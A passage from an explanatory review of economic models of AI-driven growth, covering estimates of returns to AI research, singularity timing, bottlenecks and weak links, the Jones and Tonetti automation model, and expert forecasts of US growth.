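If effort and technology both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026) estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that each year recently, AI software has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the number of researchers at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the first growth rate by the second, both in logarithms, gives an r of 1.07.

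The estimates that Chan and colleagues used come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published in a field. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and averaging the results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The table shows some of the published estimates that Tadepalli collected.

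| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (an earlier estimate) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Recent AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. The central estimate for chess is below 1, so if chess software had improved itself, its progress would probably have slowed down.

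The λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas most economists assume that λ is at most 1, to allow for duplicated work. The figure may be high because computing power grew quickly over the same period. Some improvements, such as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, help much more on large computers than on small ones. Some of the gains attributed to researchers may therefore have depended on more chips, in which case r would be lower if the number of chips stopped growing.

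Other problems could push the estimates either way. They measure the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run one. Counting authors misses people in neighbouring fields who also contribute. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, although a thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill themselves describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize".

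Even a correct estimate of r would not hold forever. Chan and colleagues expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches the limits of what computers can do.

### How soon a singularity would come

By one estimate, software improvements halve the computing power needed to train a model of given ability every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this as the time for the first doubling of A. With λ − β at 0.39, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next takes 76 per cent as long. The doublings take 4.5 months, then 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI software is 512 times as good as at the start and improving ten times as fast.

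Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, calculated when the same equation reaches infinity. A doubling time of 4.5 months means growth of about 15.4 per cent a month, so the earlier formula for the time left, 1 ÷ (B × g), gives 1 ÷ (0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months. Chan and colleagues also got about 17 months, but their figure is the time until progress becomes ten times as fast. The two calculations also start differently. In Li and colleagues' version, growth accelerates from the first day, so A first doubles after only 3.9 months. If the first doubling took the full 4.5 months, the singularity would come after 19 months.

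Li and colleagues say that these figures are "not empirical forecasts", and the date is sensitive to the model's inputs. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the wait would be 23 months instead of 17. Permanently moving half of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety, would lengthen it from 17 months to 44.

Chance also makes the date less certain. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, but more often as A rises. The table shows how much the wait in this model depends on the size of each improvement.

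| Size of each improvement | Average wait (months) | Range for 90% of outcomes (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5–17.9 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4–21.0 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7–31.9 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9–57.0 |

Variation averages out over many small improvements but not over a few large ones. Large improvements also make acceleration harder to recognise in time, because an observer sees few of them before most of the wait is over.

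Uncertainty about r matters even more. When Li and colleagues let r vary over a plausible range, it was above 1 in 74 per cent of cases. The median wait in those cases was 17.3 months, but 15 per cent took more than five years and 7 per cent more than ten. If r is barely above 1, progress accelerates so slowly that it looks like steady growth for a very long time.

### What delays do to the singularity

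The equation assumes that each improvement contributes to research immediately. In practice, companies have to train, test and deploy new systems first, and the longest training runs take three months or more.

Li and colleagues added a fixed delay between an improvement and its use in research. However short the delay, A stays finite at every date for any value of r. If the delay is three months, today's software determines how many AI researchers can be at work over the next three months. That number is finite, so they can make only finite progress in that time. The same is true of every later three-month period.

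Growth can still be superexponential. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software then takes about 6.4 months to go from a thousandfold to a millionfold improvement, and about as long again to reach a trillionfold one.

The delay also matters well before A becomes enormous. With the λ and β that Chan and colleagues used, progress would be ten times as fast after 17 months if there were no delay, but only about 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast if every improvement were delayed by three months, depending on how quickly software had been improving beforehand. But companies can deploy some improvements, such as better instructions or further training of an existing model, within days, so a three-month delay on everything is probably too long.

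Ord reaches the same conclusion with a more general argument. A singularity requires the time between one generation of AI and the next to shrink rapidly towards zero, and no physical process can keep getting faster in that way for ever. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough. In its model, companies that share improvements can set off an acceleration together even if none of them could do so alone.

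### How many researchers can work at once

A larger AI workforce helps only if enough useful work can be done in parallel. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first, whereas a second factory doubles the output of goods.

The standard equation allows for some duplicated work, but it also implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. AI researchers would face similar limits, because many steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers would have to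 divide up the work, learn from one another's results and avoid repeating them.

Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulation of the factory, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". The outcome depends on how quickly they improve.

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does the research |
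|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | Progress explodes as in the standard model |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than AI software | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain exponential growth | The growth rate may rise, but it does not keep rising |

An r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion on fixed computing power, but may not be enough. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held progress back more than any difficulty in using them, so historical data provide little evidence about the limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise lists the return to research outside periods of steady growth as something researchers still have to measure. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra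 agents stop helping.

AI researchers might well be easier to coordinate than people. New copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and read one another's records immediately. But copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Computing power could be another limit, because researchers need it for experiments. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments do have to grow this way. Researchers can predict some results for large models from very small ones, but other ideas work only at a large scale.

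### Efficiency and capability

Using a single measure of software quality, A, is also a problem because, if A is efficiency, it implies that enough copies of a weak AI model can replace a strong one. Tadepalli notes that, by the same reasoning, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less and less computing power for its tasks, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power is spread over more and more tasks.

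Each kind of improvement has its own version of r. For efficiency, r is the 1.07 given above. For capability, Tadepalli used the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the research work that only people could do before. These figures give an r for capability of 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

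When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are noisy and the ranges are partly a matter of choice. The model also leaves out the need for computing power for training and experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both returns are above 1.

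The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ about tenfold. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, far more than knowing any other input would.

### Feedback between software, chips and the wider economy

All of these models hold the number of chips fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, drop that assumption and treat the economy as a network of research sectors that can help one another. Better software helps design better chips, which run more AI researchers, creating a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes superexponential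 if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A simplified version shows how the loops add up. The total amount of AI labour is roughly

software quality × chip quality × number of chips

Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector and AI labour grows by 1 per cent. Research effort then grows by f per cent, and growth accelerates if the resulting improvements raise AI labour by more than another 1 per cent. The size of those improvements depends on r, the percentage by which technology improves for each 1 per cent increase in research effort. For software, r is 1.39. For chips it is about 5, the inverse of the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found. For technology in general it is 0.32, which raises output by 0.53 per cent once investment in machinery has caught up (0.32 divided by 0.6, labour's exponent in production).

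| Effect of 1% more AI labour | Further rise in AI labour (%) |
|---|---|
| Better software | 1.39 × f |
| Better chips | 5 × f |
| Better technology elsewhere, so more money for chips | 0.53 × f |
| AI produces more goods and services, so more money for chips | 1 × f |
| Total | 7.92 × f |

The total passes 1 when f is about 13 per cent. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by the same four economists, gives the same threshold for their full model. They add that automating 8 per cent of tasks would be enough to double the steady growth rate of output.

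Such a low threshold depends heavily on chip research. If r for chips were 2 instead of 5, the simplified calculation would put the threshold at 20 per cent. The threshold is also only where growth starts to accelerate, and just above it, output could take many decades to become very large.

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues based on recent trends in AI, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. In the simplified calculation, that 5 per cent adds about 0.33 to the return from software. With an r of only 0.83, as in chess, growth from software research alone would fade, but the extra 0.33 would bring the total to 1.16 and make growth accelerate.

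Both the threshold and the six-year figure assume that no task is essential, so the economy can make up for slow progress in one task by doing more of the others. If some tasks are bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less output than the last. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still become explosive in that case if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but automation would have to continue past 13 per cent.

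### From faster AI progress to faster world output

The models that cover only software do not include world output. If AI software became 500 times as efficient, companies could do the same AI work with a five-hundredth of the computing power, but output would rise only if they found more work for AI to do.

Much of the remaining work is physical. The formula that Erdil and Besiroglu used for human services gives a rough estimate of how much this would limit output. If half of all work still needed people, unlimited AI labour in the other half could raise output at most 11-fold with their elasticity of 0.71, and less than threefold with an elasticity of 0.33. Over ten years, those increases would mean growth of 27 or 11 per cent a year. Both rates are below the threshold for explosive growth, so explosive growth would probably require robots as well as software.

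Chips are the most direct link between software and the physical economy. Researchers can use better software almost immediately, but better chips usually require years of building and manufacturing. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues, mostly because companies have spent far more on it. Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, so the stock can keep growing this fast only if chips become much cheaper or output grows much faster.

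Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself at roughly 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. Its estimates are higher for the slower loops. An acceleration that started in chip factories would raise measured output more directly than one confined to software, because it would require building factories and power plants.

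Robots would similarly have to go from better designs to mass production. AI researchers could design robots and write their control software faster, but they would still need to test the robots in the real world, and manufacturers would still need motors, metals and electricity.

Firms and governments also have to put the technology to use. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines, which AI might design very quickly but people would still have to manufacture, distribute and give to patients one at a time. They accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supplies of special materials and regulation all take time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones argues that the effect on any field depends on the share of its research tasks that AI does, how productive AI is at them, and how much the remaining tasks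 hold the field back. These factors could differ greatly between software, where a test may take seconds, and cancer drugs, where a trial takes years.

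## Growth accounting and the case for slow acceleration

The tasks that AI can't do could hold back the whole economy as well as research. Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that improves slowly. The idea predates the debate about AI. In Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development, the worst step in a complicated process limits what all the others can achieve. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) explains that the theory was partly inspired by the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made one of its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle.

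Charles Jones uses the same idea to argue that AI could speed up growth, but only gradually. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to do part of the work. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

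### A worked example

The effect of a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a journey takes 100 minutes, 50 of them on a train, a faster train could at most double the average speed, even if it took no time. If only 2 of the 100 minutes were on the train, it could raise the average speed by at most about 2 per cent.

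In general, if σ is 0.5 and tasks worth a share s of output become infinitely productive, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − s). For any σ below 1, the formula is

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of output made infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
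| Half | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Most of the gain comes with the last tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, making the first half of tasks infinitely productive doubles output, and so does raising that share from 98 to 99 per cent. If σ is 1 or more, the remaining tasks don't limit output, so infinite productivity in a single task would make output infinite.

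The first row corresponds to software, which is about 2 per cent of American output. The second corresponds to cognitive work, which is about a third of output if it earns half of all pay and pay is two-thirds of output. With σ at 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1 per cent, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by just under a fifth. Jones's published essay, as Conversable Economist reports it, assumes that cognitive work is half of all inputs and still puts the gain at only 19 per cent, which implies a σ of about 0.2.

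These gains are small partly because the calculation keeps workers and machines in their existing tasks. If they could all move to the tasks that still needed them, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ), as in the formula Erdil and Besiroglu used for human services. With σ at 0.5, perfecting half the economy would then quadruple output instead of doubling it. With σ at 0.3, the gain from perfecting cognitive work could be as much as 78 per cent instead of 19. The true figure would probably be lower, since not every accountant can become an electrician, but many people would change jobs over a few decades.

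### How easily can tasks replace one another?

All of this depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody has measured directly. Economists have instead estimated the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. A review of many studies puts it at about 0.3 on average, and some recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. These figures include firms' ability to hand tasks over to machines, so σ should be lower.

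The share of American business income earned from computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. The amount of computing grew enormously, but its price fell even faster. If tasks could easily replace one another, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it became cheap.

Weak links also show up within jobs. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, which Jones attributes to the many parts of the job other than reading scans. But this evidence is about machines that can do part of a job, and may not apply to machines that can do all of it.

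### Measuring automation since 1950

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. Their model takes the pace of automation as given and assumes that machines never get better at the tasks they take over. The remaining tasks can keep growth moderate, though growth can still explode if machines take over all of production and research. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later let the machines improve too, and found that growth could then be steady even when automation was far from complete, because automation raises machines' share of income while cheaper machines lower it.

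In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford combined this kind of model with growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. Their main data cover American private businesses from 1950 to 2023. They also studied farming since 1950 and four other industries from 1987 to 2017. The results below come from the March 2026 version.

In their model, firms use people or machines for each task, whichever cost less. A firm switches to a machine at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving while people hardly do. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is therefore

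TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline combines people's own improvement with every other source of growth, such as better-quality products. Official statistics already remove the effect of more education, so people's own improvement here means getting better at a task without new machines or extra schooling. Jones and Tonetti think a graduate today, working without a computer, would probably not be much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

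Estimating the baseline requires knowing how fast machines took over tasks. As they take over tasks, the same workers are spread over fewer tasks, so labour productivity rises even if nobody gets better at anything. With σ at 0.3 and machines taking over 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, this effect is 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent. TFP grew by 1.2 per cent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so machines must have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

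This figure is a minimum if the tasks that firms automate next have labour costs at least as high as the average remaining task. That assumption is plausible but untested. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. People are slow at arithmetic, for example, so paying them to do it was expensive and it was worth building machines to do it instead.

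The pace of automation is the most uncertain input. No official statistics record when each task was automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. The tool listed at least 100 essential tasks for each part of the economy, all of which people could in principle do, and estimated how automated each one was at different dates. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The table gives the main results.

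| Part of the US economy | Machines' lead over people (percentage points a year, at least) | Share of TFP growth lost if automation had stopped (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| All private business, stopped in 1950 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Farming, stopped in 1950 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers, stopped in 1987 | 9.5 | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, stopped in 1987 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail, stopped in 1987 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software, stopped in 1987 | 3.8 | 50% |

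For the last column, Jones and Tonetti imagined that machines kept improving at the tasks they already did but never took on new ones. Those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. In private business, capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, when it was actually 42 per cent. Jones and Tonetti assume that engineers would have improved the old machines just as quickly, although they would have had less reason to.

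Halving the pace of automation cuts machines' lead in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1. Changing σ matters less, but it still moves the 87 per cent figure to 57 per cent with σ at 0.1 and 134 per cent with σ at 0.5. (A figure above 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen.) In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" and said they planned to improve them. The results are good evidence, if the model is right, that automation must keep spreading to sustain growth, but the exact figures deserve little confidence.

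### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks in both research and production, which leads to more ideas. But each advance makes the next one harder, at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

In one of two runs of the model, machines keep the 3.6-point lead over people that they have had in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 per cent richer than they would be if growth had stayed constant.

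In the other version, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead is 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent a year, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and is close to 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. The starting rate is about twice the American economy's long-run growth rate, so this version shows what would happen if every industry suddenly behaved like the computer industry.

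Each simulation has three variants, which differ in what happens to the last tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 per cent a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the middle variant, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

When machines keep only their past lead, the three variants look almost the same for the next 75 years. If the model is right, the growth rate over most of this century would not show whether growth would eventually explode or nearly stagnate.

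The outcome in the middle variant depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to automation and back to ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth settles at

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

In the slow simulation, Φ is 0.95 and population grows by 1 per cent a year, so growth in income per person would eventually reach 19 per cent a year. But reaching that rate would take a very long time, and the rate depends heavily on both assumptions. It would be 9 per cent if Φ were 0.90, or about 6 per cent if population grew by only 0.3 per cent a year.

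Jones and Tonetti also give a formula that roughly connects Φ to the historical data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + pace of automation ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ growth of total output

With people improving by 0.5 per cent a year, automation at 1.7 per cent, σ at 0.3 and output growing by 3 per cent, Φ is 0.98. It would pass 1 if automation ran at 1.75 per cent. Nobody knows the pace of automation that precisely, so we can't tell from the historical figures whether growth explodes in this variant. The figures better support the forecast of slow growth over the next few decades, because even a Φ slightly above 1 would take a very long time to matter.

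### How the results have changed

The paper is still a draft, and its numbers have changed a good deal within a few months. The table compares results from January 2026, the March version and slides Jones presented in May.

| Result | January | March | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people, all sectors studied (points a year) | at least 5 | at least 3 | not given |
| TFP growth lost without new automation since 1950 | essentially all | 87% | not given |
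| Extra income per person in 2060 if past patterns continue | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Growth in 2040 if all machines improve like computers | not given | just under 10% | 13% |

The choice of σ explains much of the change. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.5 in slides they presented on 9 January. That made Φ 1.40, so even the middle variant reached infinite income, though only after 178 years. When they lowered σ to 0.3 in March, that variant no longer reached infinite income, but the forecast for 2060 changed much less.

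*Past Automation and Future*, Balsinde's summary of a talk in February, gives another figure for automation's share of past growth, "around half". The figures differ partly because automation can be defined in different ways. If it means only the moment of switching from a person to a machine, its contribution in this model is zero. If it also includes everything the machine later adds, its contribution is larger the further back one starts counting.

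### Bottlenecks in research

Research has weak links, as production does, so faster research may not be a way around the weak links in production. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. A small improvement in the machines speeds up research only in proportion to their share of the budget. If machines account for 20 per cent of spending, making them 10 per cent better speeds up research by about 2 per cent.

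The tasks that people still do eventually limit how much large improvements in AI can speed up research. With σ at 0.5, the model implies that if AI did half of all research tasks infinitely well, a given budget would produce progress at most four times as fast as people could alone. If AI did 90 per cent of the tasks, the limit would be 100 times. These limits are higher than those for production in the table above because the laboratory can move its money to the remaining tasks.

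Even a hundredfold acceleration in one field would have a limited effect on total output if that field improved only a few tasks. Bottlenecks in production would then add to those in research, a combination Benjamin Jones calls "double bottlenecks". Economists have yet to measure how severe these bottlenecks are in each field.

### Estimates for the next ten years

Some economists have asked only what AI might do within a decade. Jones and Tonetti cite a well-known 2024 estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise American TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his data choices and got 0.7 points a year.

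After ten years, productivity would be less than 1 per cent higher than otherwise under the first estimate and about 7 per cent higher under the second. The size of this gap suggests that the low figure depended heavily on debatable inputs. Growth would stay far below 30 per cent under either estimate, but both cover the decade after 2024 and are of little use for predicting growth at a later time when machines might do nearly everything.

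### Is past automation a good guide?

The data scientist Dominic Coey thinks the weak-link model is a reasonable account of the past but won't persuade people who expect AI to be different. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), he points out that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its parts ten years ago. Responding to the January version, he suggests several changes.

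One extension of the model would let researchers concentrate on the bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, but in reality companies would pay most to automate the tasks that hold back the rest. The model includes part of this incentive, because firms switch to machines sooner when wages rise, but it doesn't let them direct research towards particular tasks. Allowing this would probably speed up growth, though some tasks may stay difficult however much companies spend on them.

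Coey also notes that the model treats all ideas as one stock, so AI can't improve itself faster than it improves everything else. The models of automated AI research do allow AI to improve itself faster. AI might also change the research process, for example by making it easier to find and combine earlier work, but the simulations assume that ideas will keep getting harder to find at the old rate.

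Coey also suggests that companies might build up a stock of digital workers, which would relieve the main shortage in the model, human labour. People might also use AI to get better at the bottleneck tasks. The model rules this out by assuming that either a person or a machine does each task, but many people already work with AI. Coey didn't model these changes, and acknowledges that suggesting them is much easier.

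Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because he thinks robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a confused patient through the night. McCluskey expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth depends on.

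McCluskey argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is partly right, but energy, materials and construction time could also be weak links, and he himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030.

His evidence for the date is weaker. He relies on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete in METR's tests, but those are mostly software tasks, and he assumes the trend will extend to physical work. Moravec's paradox is a reason for doubt, since the movements people find easy have often been the hardest for machines. Jones points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot car race showed that they could work. But the data Jones and Tonetti used end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about the systems that changed McCluskey's mind. Even Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that this kind of automation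 "feels a little different".

### How fast the last tasks would have to fall

The two sides can be compared by asking how quickly machines would have to take over the remaining tasks. In the Jones and Tonetti model, as long as capital's share of income is stable, output per worker grows at roughly

people's improvement + pace of automation ÷ (1 − σ)

If σ is 0.3, growth of 30 per cent a year requires machines to take over about a fifth of the remaining tasks every year. The historical pace was 1.7 per cent a year in private business and 4.2 per cent in the computer industry. People did about 19 per cent of tasks in 2023. After ten years, they would do 16 per cent at the private-business pace, 12 per cent at the computer industry's pace, and 2 per cent if machines took over a fifth of the remaining tasks each year.

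Explosive growth is therefore still possible despite weak links, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also found, but it requires automation about twelve times as fast as in the past.

A fifth a year may be a low estimate for some kinds of work. Tadepalli's calculations imply that AI's ability to do AI research tasks is growing much faster than that. But before AI does a task throughout the economy, firms also have to buy the machines, reorganise the work and satisfy regulators. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, according to Jones.

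Even if growth stayed slow, other things could change quickly. Jones argues that weak links may make some dangers arrive sooner, because breaking a single link can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to output, but somebody could use it to attack the financial system.

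## Forecasts, market prices and current growth figures

Most economists expect AI to change growth only slightly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In every group, the median forecast for American growth up to 2030 was about 2.5 per cent a year, just above the recent average of 2.4 per cent.

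### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

Karger and colleagues wanted to separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the economy. They described three levels of AI progress by 2030, and asked how likely each was and how fast the economy would grow if it happened. The table gives some of their examples.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software work | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI reviews literature as well as a capable PhD student | AI can do half of the jobs that take a person a day | Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes |
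| Moderate | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI can do almost all jobs that take five days | Robots do the dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | AI cuts years of research to months or days | AI is better than every freelancer | Robots can help in any home or factory |

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. The scenarios did not specify how widely firms would use AI, and the instructions mentioned that regulation or practical difficulties might delay that use.

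On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent probability, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. The next table compares the groups' median growth forecasts for the United States, in per cent a year. The range in the last column runs from the median low forecast to the median high forecast. Respondents gave growth a 10 per cent chance of falling below their low forecast and a 10 per cent chance of exceeding their high one.

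| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Range if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| General public | 59% | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |

Every group's median forecast was far below the 30 per cent growth that many growth models predict once machines can replace workers, though some AI experts forecast growth well above 10 per cent in the rapid scenario. Even the economists' 2.5 per cent was higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

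### Why rapid AI progress changed the forecasts so little

The economists' growth forecasts would have been low even if they had been certain of rapid AI progress. For 2025–29, their median forecasts were 2.0 per cent in the slow scenario, 2.6 in the moderate one and 3.3 in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives 2.5 per cent, the same as their overall forecast. Putting all the weight on the rapid scenario would raise that by less than one percentage point.

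In their written explanations, economists most often mentioned that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, shortages of chips and energy, and work that would still need people (the weak links described in the previous section). In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Their median forecast in that scenario was therefore for output per hour to grow by 4 per cent a year, somewhat faster than total output.

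These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they support the forecast for 2045–49 much less well. By then, AI and robots that are better than people at most tasks, at no greater cost, would have been available for at least 15 years. For growth to be only 3.5 per cent, firms would have to be very slow to use them, or the tasks still done by people would have to hold back nearly everything else. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may also have stayed close to past growth rates because the survey displayed them prominently.

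Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth explained 16 per cent of the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about the pace of AI progress explained only 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest was individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued, by contrast, that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will become.

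This comparison probably understates the disagreement about AI, because the rapid scenario has no upper limit. One economist might imagine AI that barely meets the scenario's definition and another AI that far exceeds it, and the analysis would treat any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The sample may also have missed people with the most extreme expectations, since fewer than 150 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey.

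### AI progress since the survey

The survey ended before the AI advances of late 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days.

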